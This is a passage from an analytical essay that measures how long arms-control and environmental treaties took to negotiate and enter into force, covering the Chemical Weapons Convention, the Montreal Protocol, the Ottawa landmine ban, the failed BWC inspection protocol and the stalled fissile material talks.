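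Even then, the United States wanted to keep a small reserve until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and to keep the right to retaliate. It gave up both on 13 May 1991, soon after the Gulf War, in which its troops had faced an Iraqi army with chemical weapons. President Bush promised to destroy all American stocks within ten years of the treaty's entry into force (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). He also asked negotiators to set a target date for finishing the treaty and to meet continuously if necessary. Wagner wrote a year later that "a real sense of urgency" had developed only since 1991.

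In January 1992 the Conference told the committee to reach a final agreement that year. In March Australia submitted a complete treaty, which kept the agreed language and suggested compromises on the open points. Evans (1993), the foreign minister who presented it, said the strategy had worked and gave much of the credit to his own diplomats. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with his claim. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) shows that the chairman issued a paper for the final phase in May and a full draft treaty in June. Australia probably sped up a negotiation that was already close to its end, because the two largest owners of chemical weapons had by then settled their main differences.

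New problems arose in the last months of the negotiations. In February 1992 Russia announced that it might need more than ten years to destroy its weapons, and that it needed to convert some of its weapons factories to civilian use instead of demolishing them. The negotiators allowed extensions and conversions under strict conditions. In June a group of twelve developing countries, including China, India and Iran, submitted amendments. They objected, among other things, to the Australia Group, a set of mostly Western countries that coordinated their controls on chemical exports. Its members promised in August to review the controls, with the aim of lifting them for treaty members that complied with the treaty.

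A dispute over tear gas and herbicides dated back to the Vietnam War, and negotiators did not settle it until June 1992. The treaty forbids the use of tear gas "as a method of warfare" but mentions herbicides only in its preamble. Asian governments never agreed on how to divide their seats on the executive council, despite a final attempt that interrupted the Conference's last day, but none of them blocked the treaty over the disagreement. The Conference adopted the text on 3 September.

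### From signature to entry into force

The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed it within three days. It took effect more than four years later, on 29 April 1997. The negotiators had planned for part of this gap by setting entry into force at 180 days after the 65th ratification, and no sooner than two years after the treaty opened for signature. This gave a preparatory commission time to set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which would carry out inspections. According to the OPCW (2020), the commission met for 16 sessions, recruited trainee inspectors and resolved several questions about verification that the negotiators had left open.

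The other two years and three months were due to slow ratification. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify only on 31 October 1996, which fixed the date of entry into force. Some governments then hurried to ratify. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute, counted 74 ratifications on 15 April 1997, and Kenyon counts 87 by the time the treaty took effect two weeks later. The United States ratified four days before the treaty took effect, after a long fight in the Senate, and Russia followed in November. Neither was among the first 65, so the treaty could in principle have taken effect without the two countries that had declared the largest stockpiles.

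American companies came under the treaty even later. Two years after it took effect, the United States had not passed and implemented the legislation needed to collect data from its chemical industry, so the OPCW had inspected no civilian plants there. Kenyon reports that this strained other countries' willingness to keep accepting inspections of their own.

### How much of the delay was political

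Published figures for the length of the negotiations differ widely. The *Chemical Weapons* page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) gives 12 years, which fits a count from the 1980 working group. Walker counts about twenty years, starting from the biological treaty, and SIPRI dates the start to 1968. Wagner's note dates the first discussions to 1961 and the formal mandate to 1983, though most accounts date the mandate to 1984. The table gives each interval in years, rounded to a whole number where the starting month is uncertain.

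| Counted from | To adoption, September 1992 | To entry into force, April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| Geneva agenda, 1968 | 24 | 29 |
| Soviet agreement to treat biological weapons first, March 1971 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| First draft treaty on chemical weapons alone, 1972 | 20 | 25 |
| Working group, March 1980 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| American draft, April 1984, the year of the negotiating mandate | 8.4 | 13.0 |
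| Soviet acceptance of mandatory challenge inspections, 1987 | 5 | 10 |
| American concessions, May 1991 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Signature, January 1993 | – | 4.3 |

The same committee finished the biological weapons treaty during the Cold War, so the blocs could evidently agree on some treaties despite their distrust. That distrust ruled out compulsory inspections, however, and Western governments would not accept a chemical weapons treaty without them. The disagreement lasted from the early 1970s until 1987. Officials did useful technical work in those years, especially after 1984, but drafting alone could not have produced a treaty that both sides would accept.

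The five years after 1987 are harder to divide between political disputes and technical work. The American claims to a reserve stock and a right of retaliation were political, and Bush dropped them in a single statement. No leader could have settled factory inspections that way, because officials had to sort chemicals into lists, set thresholds for thousands of plants, and run trials to find out how much an inspector could see without learning a company's or an army's other secrets.

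The treaty was adopted eight years after the negotiating mandate and five years after the Soviet Union changed its position on inspections. Governments that had agreed on inspections from the start might therefore have needed five to eight years. On that estimate, politics caused roughly two-thirds or more of the 24 years between the Geneva agenda and the final text. This estimate is rough because distrust was also one reason the treaty needed such detailed inspections.

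## The Montreal Protocol, 1974 to 1990

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where the gas absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. States adopted it in September 1987, and people often cite it as a treaty made quickly. The Rapid Transition Alliance says it was in place "just two years after the hole was discovered" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* also uses the phrase "just two years". The negotiations took only nine months if counted from the first session of the protocol talks, in December 1986.

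Both counts are arithmetically correct but start too late. When the talks opened, delegates already had the fifth revised draft of the protocol, and twelve years had passed since the first scientific warning about the chemicals.

### From a hypothesis to national bans

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, date from the 1930s. They are cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, so manufacturers put them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, concluded that this stability made them dangerous. Because CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation eventually splits them and releases chlorine. Two researchers at the University of Michigan had suggested a year earlier that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain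 reaction lasting decades, but nobody then knew of a large source of it.

Industry disputed the theory, and the evidence remained incomplete throughout the negotiations. Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, recalled in testimony to the US Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005).

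The United States and some Nordic states banned CFCs from most aerosols anyway, according to Smith (2010), a former State Department official. Benedick said in a lecture to physicists that American consumers had abandoned CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, so the market collapsed before the government regulated it.

International work began with research. In March 1977 a meeting of experts in Washington adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, and in May the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) created a committee to coordinate the studies. In April 1980 UNEP's governing council, made up of member states, recommended that countries cut their use of the two main CFCs and stop adding capacity to make them, but the recommendation was not binding.

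### The drafting group and the Vienna Convention

In May 1981 the council set up a group of legal and technical experts to draft a framework convention. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985) lists seven meetings over the next three years, totalling about six weeks. Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a draft convention to the first meeting, in January 1982. By October 1983 they had also proposed an annex to limit CFCs.

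The experts agreed on general duties to study and protect the ozone layer, but not on the limits. By January 1985 they had two rival proposals. Canada, speaking for six countries, offered a choice of four options, which the European Community described as essentially a ban on CFCs in aerosols. The Community proposed to cap CFC production capacity. An American delegate objected that the cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. The Community replied that an aerosol ban would not cover the CFCs used in refrigeration, foam and solvents.

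Both criticisms had some merit. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, told the group that use of the two main CFCs in aerosols had fallen by 51 per cent since 1976, while other uses had grown by 36 per cent. Each camp was also recommending roughly what its members had already done at home, so its own industries would have had to change little.

The group sent both proposals to a conference in Vienna, which could not choose between them either. On 22 March 1985 the conference adopted the Vienna Convention without limits on CFCs. According to UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), the parties must take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, cooperate in research and exchange information. In a resolution, the conference also asked UNEP to continue work on a CFC protocol and authorised another conference to adopt it, "if possible in 1987".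 Japan recorded its view that a decision on whether to continue this work should wait for more scientific results.

This was a negotiating mandate with a target date, and it explains much of the later speed. A framework convention can postpone a dispute indefinitely, but the governments at Vienna arranged when they would return to theirs.

### The ozone hole and the protocol talks

In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. The Vienna resolution had come two months earlier, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out, although popular accounts often treat the discovery as the start of the treaty.

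The hole's influence on the talks is also less clear than those accounts suggest. Benedick says that most scientists regarded it as an anomaly during the negotiations, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Scientists did not prove that CFCs were responsible until March 1988, six months after the protocol's adoption. Still, delegates worried about the hole. UNEP's deputy director mentioned it when he opened the talks, and Argentina complained that the ozone losses were occurring close to South America. The discovery probably made governments more willing to act on incomplete evidence, though it could not settle how far they should cut CFCs.

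UNEP used much of 1986 to prepare. At workshops in Rome in May and in Leesburg, Virginia, in September, experts reviewed global CFC production and use and compared ways to control them. The formal talks opened in Geneva on 1 December.

UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) shows that governments were still far apart. The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts that might reach 95 per cent. The European Community suggested holding production of the two main CFCs at about the 1986 level and reviewing the science before going further. Delegates also disagreed about what to limit. The Community wanted to limit production, but one delegate warned that this would give existing producers a monopoly. Canada wanted national emission quotas weighted 75 per cent by gross national product and 25 per cent by population, which a delegate from a developing country called discriminatory.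 Others argued over whether the mandate, which mentioned only CFCs, allowed them to restrict related chemicals such as halons, a question the chairman, Winfried Lang of Austria, put off.

The many drafts written before Vienna saved less time than one might expect. Delegates used the fifth as their working text, but saw no point in revising most of it until they had agreed on the article containing the limits.

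After the second session, in February 1987, Lang wrote a compromise version of the disputed article, and the Community later said this had greatly helped it to rethink its position. Then, on 9 and 10 April, UNEP brought the main ozone modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, because American and European delegates had been relying on different forecasts. The scientists ran their models on the same nine scenarios and got very similar results. They predicted that a true worldwide freeze on CFC emissions would keep ozone loss below 2 per cent until 2050. Later that month, Tolba told delegates that they could no longer use scientific disagreement as a reason to oppose controls, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987).

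At that session the Community accepted a freeze, an automatic 20 per cent cut and a ban on CFC imports from countries outside the treaty. It warned that a stricter treaty might drive away important producers. The draft sent to Montreal still included a 50 per cent cut, with "eight" and "ten" years in brackets as alternative deadlines. The conference opened on 14 September and adopted the protocol on 16 September.

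UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. For three halons, it required only a freeze, starting in 1992. Negotiators resolved the argument over measurement by limiting both production and consumption, and they defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Developing countries that used little CFC could delay each step by ten years.

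The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. A state could join it only if it also belonged to the Vienna Convention, which just seven countries had ratified by December 1986. At Montreal the European Community promised that its members would ratify the convention in time for the protocol's planned start. The convention took effect in September 1988, three and a half years after its adoption and three months before the protocol.

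### Nine months, two years or thirteen

The table gives the intervals in years. Those in the last column run to the London meeting, where the parties agreed to stop almost all CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000.

| Counted from | To adoption, September 1987 | To entry into force, January 1989 | To agreed phase-out, June 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
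| World Plan of Action, March 1977 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| Decision to draft a framework convention, May 1981 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Nordic proposal for CFC limits, no later than October 1983 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Vienna Convention and mandate for a protocol, March 1985 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Ozone-hole paper, May 1985 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| First session of the protocol talks, December 1986 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

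The nine-month figure is the length of a second attempt to agree on limits. Governments failed to agree on any in early 1985, then settled the size and timing of the cuts between December 1986 and September 1987. An article in the magazine Resources more accurately says that talks on a protocol "resumed" in December 1986.

The two-year figure counts from a discovery that neither began the negotiations nor produced the mandate. It is coincidentally close to the 2.5 years the protocol took from its mandate. That interval is nearly the same as for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and much shorter than the 8.4 years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The protocol took 13 years from the first scientific warning, and GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* uses that count.

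### Why the last stage was short

The CFC industry was concentrated in a few countries and companies, which at first slowed the negotiations. Benedick says the European Community relied largely on data and arguments from a few firms, including ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. Company executives sat on official delegations, and the Americans once came across a Community negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. American manufacturers also opposed controls, but they wanted to know what rules they would face. When the British government stopped funding its ozone researchers in Antarctica in 1985, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association funded them instead.

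Once the United States and the Community were close to a deal, the concentration of production became an advantage, because few other countries could undermine the deal. In 1990 the protocol had 60 parties, well under half the world's states, but they accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption. China and India had not joined, and the negotiators had not waited for them. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" needing a "rich man's solution".

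The treaty also dealt with the risk that CFC production would move to countries outside it. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties. Within three years they had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, with a view to banning those imports too. Countries outside the treaty could avoid the bans by showing that they met the same limits. The American delegation had said in April 1987 that it wanted to make staying out unprofitable. These measures made it safer to start with a limited group of countries, which shortened the negotiations. Even so, about 100 UN members were still outside in 1990, and large developing countries wanted money and technology before they joined.

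The negotiators promised cuts in CFCs before industry had affordable substitutes for many uses, and gave it until 1998 to halve consumption. In January 1985 Canada had pointed out that alternatives to CFCs in sprays were effective and cheaper, but that those for refrigeration and foam were costly. Governments that opposed controls insisted that substitutes did not exist or were impractical. Once the European Community had accepted cuts, it argued that a shrinking supply would push users towards other products.

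Companies then found substitutes faster than many had expected. The telephone company AT&T, for example, worked with a Florida citrus grower on new solvents for cleaning circuit boards. By 1990 many industrialised countries reported being well ahead of the treaty's schedule. Substitutes therefore better explain why the protocol was tightened so quickly than why it was adopted.

Existing US restrictions on aerosols also helped. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, argues that the Reagan administration used the protocol to impose on other countries a level of protection that Americans already had. But the administration was divided, and Benedick recalls that some officials tried to have him replaced a few months before the final conference.

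### How the parties could tighten the limits

Governments could accept a 50 per cent cut despite the uncertain science because they had also agreed on a way to revise it. The procedure for chemicals already covered by the treaty has four steps:

1. Expert panels review the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence. The parties then assess the limits, for the first time in 1990 and at least every four years after that.
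2. If the evidence supports a change, the treaty's secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided that it represents at least half of the parties' total consumption.
4. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties. It binds all of them, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

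A government that ratified the protocol therefore also accepted future cuts it might oppose. The consumption requirement gave the largest consumers some protection, because a majority of small consumers could not impose cuts on them.

Adding a chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties needed the procedure almost at once. About two weeks after the Montreal conference, researchers in Antarctica announced preliminary results showing high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs and halons had caused the loss, and found that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The models behind the protocol had not predicted the Antarctic hole or the extent of the losses elsewhere, so they were probably also underestimating future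 damage.

The parties first met in Helsinki in 1989 and agreed in principle to strengthen the treaty. Four expert panels reported that year, and in late August delegates met in Nairobi to combine the reports and prepare proposals. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), Tolba told the London meeting in June 1990 that the original targets would not save the ozone layer.

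In London the parties changed the treaty by both adjustment and amendment. The adjustments replaced the 50 per cent cut planned for 1998 with cuts of 50 per cent in 1995, 85 per cent in 1997 and 100 per cent in 2000. They also ended halon production by 2000, except for essential uses, and called for another review in 1992 to see whether the cuts could come sooner (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1991). The amendment added more chemicals, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

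The parties adopted the adjustments and the amendment at the same meeting, so the dates they took effect show how much time ratification took. The adjustments took effect for all parties on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting. The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting, and only for states that had ratified it.

Governments could use adjustments to speed up the response only once the treaty existed. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, and Tolba told delegates in London that the Antarctic hole would take 80 years to close even if all production of ozone-depleting chemicals stopped immediately.

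## The Ottawa landmine treaty, 1992 to 1999

The Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for it in October 1996, and 122 states signed it fourteen months later. Its sponsors went ahead without several of the largest owners of mines, whereas the negotiators of the nuclear and chemical treaties had spent years waiting for the largest owners of those weapons to agree with each other.

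### The campaign and the failed revision

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, after seeing mines harm civilians in their work after wars had ended. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines the same month.

The existing rules on mines were in a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Geneva agreement under which states later discussed autonomous weapons. The protocol restricted how armies used mines but did not ban them. Governments tried to strengthen it at a review conference that worked by consensus and closed on 3 May 1996. By then, more than 40 states wanted a total ban, but the amended protocol fell far short of one. It defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that governments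 would evade the rules by claiming that their mines had some other primary purpose. Maslen and Herby (1998), two of the ICRC's delegates to the final negotiations, recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that many people nevertheless considered this the strictest agreement then possible.

As the conference closed, Canada invited the states that favoured a ban to a strategy meeting in Ottawa. Fifty attended as full participants from 3 to 5 October, and another 24, including Russia, India and Pakistan, sent observers. Axworthy ended his closing speech by asking all governments to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The delegates had not expected this, and only about 50 governments had publicly supported a ban.

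The failed revision saved the later negotiators some work. They copied its definition of a "transfer" of mines almost word for word and based their definition of a mine on the one in the amended protocol.

### From Ottawa to Oslo

Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks of Axworthy's speech, borrowing from the landmine protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a binding ban and finish negotiating it as soon as possible.

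Representatives of 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and Austria issued a second version on 14 March. The final treaty kept that version's title and much of its text. Germany hosted a meeting on verification in Bonn in April. In June, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, where 97 of them signed a declaration that sent Austria's third draft to a negotiating conference in Oslo.

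The Oslo conference, which was limited to three weeks, opened on 1 September and adopted the treaty on 18 September. States signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. Maslen and Herby count 121 signatories, but most other sources give 122.

The treaty needed 40 ratifications and took effect on 1 March 1999, six months after the 40th. It may well have entered into force faster than any other multilateral arms treaty that needed dozens of ratifications. Canada's Library of Parliament calls it the fastest of all multilateral arms treaties, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), but the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests, which needed only three ratifications, took effect about two months after signature.

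### Why fourteen months were enough

The voting rule probably mattered most. At Oslo, delegates could settle any question by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. The review conference is an unusually close comparison because it dealt with the same weapon a year earlier, with many of the same governments. Its consensus rule led to a much weaker result.

The sponsors also controlled who could vote. Only states that had endorsed a comprehensive ban by supporting the Brussels declaration counted as participants at Oslo. Everyone else was an observer. Delegates therefore argued about the terms of a ban and not about whether to have one. In Brussels, one state had asked for permission to use mines "in exceptional circumstances". It tried again in Oslo, proposing a "temporary arrangement" for national security, which the other participants firmly rejected.

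The negotiators were much more flexible about deadlines. Austria's first draft gave states one year to destroy their stockpiles and five years to clear mined land. Several governments called this unrealistic, and the final treaty allows four years for stockpiles and ten for clearance, with extensions of up to ten years at a time. These concessions added little time to the negotiations, but some of the clearance work has continued ever since. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), 26 of the 32 countries that still had clearance deadlines to meet had been working on clearance for 20 years or more.

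Negotiating an inspection system might have delayed the treaty for years. Some governments wanted one like the system for chemical weapons. Others, along with the ICRC, thought a clear prohibition mattered more, and a few warned that detailed checks could discourage states from joining. The Bonn meeting, which 121 countries attended, did not settle the argument. The negotiators eventually required each state to report on its stocks and minefields, and let the parties send a fact-finding mission if they doubted a member's compliance. Even these modest provisions were hard to agree on and fill the longest article in the treaty, so delegates probably could not have designed a full inspectorate before December.

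The landmine negotiators also had an easier job than the chemical weapons negotiators. Anti-personnel mines have no civilian use, so there were no civilian factories to monitor. After the signing, the campaign took on much of the monitoring itself. In June 1998 it set up a network of researchers who collect public information and publish a report every year, but they have no right to inspect anything.

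The fixed signing date, which the Brussels declaration repeated, put pressure on everyone. Maslen and Herby also credit the conference's South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, and the press coverage after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. She had campaigned against landmines and died the day before the Oslo conference opened.

### The intervals

The table gives each interval in years. It includes signature because the well-known figure of fourteen months counts up to the signing in Ottawa, although the text was ready after eleven and a half months.

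| Counted from | To adoption, September 1997 | To signature, December 1997 | To entry into force, March 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First landmine protocol, October 1980 | 16.9 | 17.1 | 18.4 |
| Founding of the campaign, October 1992 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Weak revision of the protocol, May 1996 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Axworthy's challenge, October 1996 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| UN resolution, December 1996 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
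| Brussels declaration, June 1997 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The negotiating mandate is hard to date. The General Assembly's resolution named no forum, so strictly speaking the mandate was the Brussels declaration, twelve weeks before adoption. But by then Austria had written three drafts, which governments had been discussing since February. Axworthy's challenge is a fairer starting point, though he was one minister speaking for one country. Counted from his challenge, the treaty took about a year to adopt, compared with 2.5 years from mandate to adoption for the Montreal Protocol and 2.6 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

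Counting from October 1996 leaves out the four years in which campaigners drew attention to a problem that few diplomats had noticed and won the support of some 50 governments. Axworthy's invitation depended on that support. Counted from 1992, the treaty still took only about five years, so it was quick by either measure.

### The states that stayed out

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Nor have Iran, Israel, Myanmar or either of the Koreas.

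The American case best shows what the sponsors gave up. President Clinton was an early supporter of a ban (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), but his government believed it still needed mines in Korea. At Oslo the United States asked for exceptions for the Korean peninsula and for anti-personnel mines built into mixed weapons systems. It also wanted mines belonging to one country but stored in another to be exempt from the duty to destroy stockpiles. Delegates discussed Korea at length and rejected all three requests. They considered letting any state postpone its obligations for a set period, but dropped the idea when the United States indicated that the proposed version would not be enough for it to join early.

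More time might not have changed this, since the United States wanted exceptions and the other delegations thought exceptions would ruin the treaty. The sponsors accepted lower participation to get a treaty quickly and to keep the ban free of exceptions. This tradeoff is harder to assess for Russia, China, India and Pakistan. None of them had endorsed a ban, and any one of them could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

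Some governments disliked this trade-off. In Brussels, Australia argued for a treaty that every country would join, and suggested that the Ottawa text might be a "permanent partial solution". The ICRC answered such worries by pointing out that two major powers had voted against the ban on dum-dum bullets in 1899, and many states took decades to ratify the Geneva Protocol on gas, yet most countries ended up observing both.

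### What changed among the non-parties

The ICRC's prediction has proved partly correct. Most of the evidence comes from the annual reports of the campaign, which has an interest in showing that its treaty works, though it also records plenty of bad news.

Production of anti-personnel mines fell in countries outside the treaty. The campaign counts four that have stopped making them: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Another twelve have not ruled out making them, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively producing or developing them in 2025.

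For about two decades the United States behaved much like a member. Abramson writes that it used the mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. The treaty can't have caused all of this restraint, because the export moratorium came four years before Axworthy's speech. The restraint was only a policy, which presidents could change. The Biden administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and on 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographical limits on their use by American forces.

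The ban seems to have had little influence on governments that were fighting and wanted mines. Myanmar's army has used them every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999. Russia has laid them on a very large scale in Ukraine since 2022, and Iran and North Korea have reportedly laid new ones along their borders.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. Ninety-four member states have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Many of those mines would probably still exist if the treaty's sponsors had waited for Russia and the United States to join.

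### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 27 December 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first states to leave the treaty, six months after giving notice. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The five withdrawals reduced membership from a peak of 166 to 161, and Lebanon's accession in May raised it to 162.

All five countries gave the threat from Russia as their reason. Estonia (2025) told the other members that it had reassessed its needs because security in the region had drastically deteriorated. The military case was less clear. Latvia's armed forces studied the question in January 2024 and advised against leaving, and that December the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that there was no need to leave. In March 2025, the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended withdrawal, saying they wanted to give their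 forces more freedom of choice.

Poland's plans go furthest. It intends to make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War, to use on its eastern border and possibly export to Ukraine, according to *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026). Finland and Lithuania also plan to start production.

These departures are arguably a delayed consequence of going ahead without Russia, because a ban leaves its members at a disadvantage if a hostile neighbour keeps the weapon. But a slower negotiation might not have prevented them, since there is no sign that Russia would have accepted a total ban in 1999 or 2005, or that it would have kept to one in Ukraine.

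Ukraine is a member, and it could not leave in the same way. The negotiators at Oslo had argued at length about withdrawal, and some wanted to forbid it because a country at war would be the most likely to want to leave. They settled on six months' notice, but a state still fighting when the notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. In December the other members declared that the treaty does not allow this, but the campaign has found that Ukraine is using anti-personnel mines.

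## Talks that stalled or left the hardest part for later

The nuclear, chemical, ozone and landmine treaties all took effect, so a base rate drawn from them alone would leave out talks that stalled or failed. Other negotiations had a mandate but went less well. Talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001. A ban on producing nuclear material for bombs has been on the agenda since 1995 without becoming a treaty, and a ban on nuclear tests, agreed in 1996, has still not taken effect. Talks on plastic pollution are about two years past their deadline. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but only after putting off its most disputed part.

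### Inspections for biological weapons

In September 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol that would add the inspections the convention lacked. Delegates from more than 50 countries began meeting in Geneva in January 1995.

*Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) reports that the group met eight times in three years and that its discussions were mostly theoretical for the first two. In mid-1997 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, combined the working papers into a rolling text like the one used in the chemical weapons talks. By the end of September it ran to 253 pages and 23 articles. Tucker called it nearly complete, but added that bracketed language had "proliferated as fast as the text".

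Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones. The equipment that grows anthrax can also make vaccines, yoghurt and beer, and a few kilograms of dried bacteria are enough for a weapon, so a violator does not need a large factory. Most European governments wanted inspectors to make random visits to declared laboratories and drug plants. The United States and Japan replied that such visits would expose trade secrets and catch nobody, since violators would work at hidden sites. Russia wanted complaints to go to the UN Security Council, where it has a veto.

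For three years the American delegation to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) talks had no agreed position on inspections, because the departments of defence, energy and commerce wanted light ones and the National Security Council wanted stricter ones. American diplomats could not even circulate substantive papers. A confrontation with Iraq over its suspected biological weapons forced a compromise in January 1998, and President Clinton called for an inspection system in his State of the Union address. In September he and the Russian president urged the negotiators to finish in their *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998). A month later a senior American official told the delegates that 1999 "should be the year of the BWC Protocol", according to a report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1998).

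The talks ran on into 2001, when Tóth replaced the bracketed draft with a compromise text. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, recounts that the July session opened with statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states, all supporting his text as the basis for a final decision that year. On 25 July the United States, under President George W. Bush, said it could not support the text "even with changes" and did not want the negotiations to continue. American officials argued that the inspections would be very unlikely to expose a cheat and might reveal the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Rissanen's *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (2001) reports that other governments decided not to finish the protocol without the United States. They also could not agree on a report of the session,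 because they disagreed about whether it should blame the Americans.

It is unclear how much depended on the change of president. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, quote Secretary of State Colin Powell as saying that the Clinton administration "probably would have come to the same conclusion". Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said his administration would have embraced the protocol. Both were defending their own side. The talks might also have failed because some governments were still using them to attack Western export controls.

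No one has revived the protocol. A working group has spent four years discussing how to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification as one of seven subjects. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Even if the group finishes on time, states would have to decide whether to negotiate inspections again.

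### Two nuclear mandates in Geneva

The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that had produced the chemical weapons treaty, received two mandates for nuclear negotiations in the 1990s. Its consensus rule kept one negotiation from properly starting and blocked the other at the end.

The fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate in March 1995, after a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, had consulted governments for about a year. The governments disagreed about whether the treaty should also cover the material that nuclear states already had. Shannon's solution was to let delegations raise the question during the negotiations, which left a dispute about the treaty's purpose unresolved.

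The Conference did not set up a negotiating committee until August 1998, and the committee met for only a few weeks. For some years afterwards, China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused. In 2009 the Conference adopted a work programme that included the treaty, but Pakistan stopped the Conference from carrying it out. Pakistan argued that a ban on future production alone would leave it permanently behind India, which had a larger stockpile. States have not concluded a treaty more than 31 years after the mandate.

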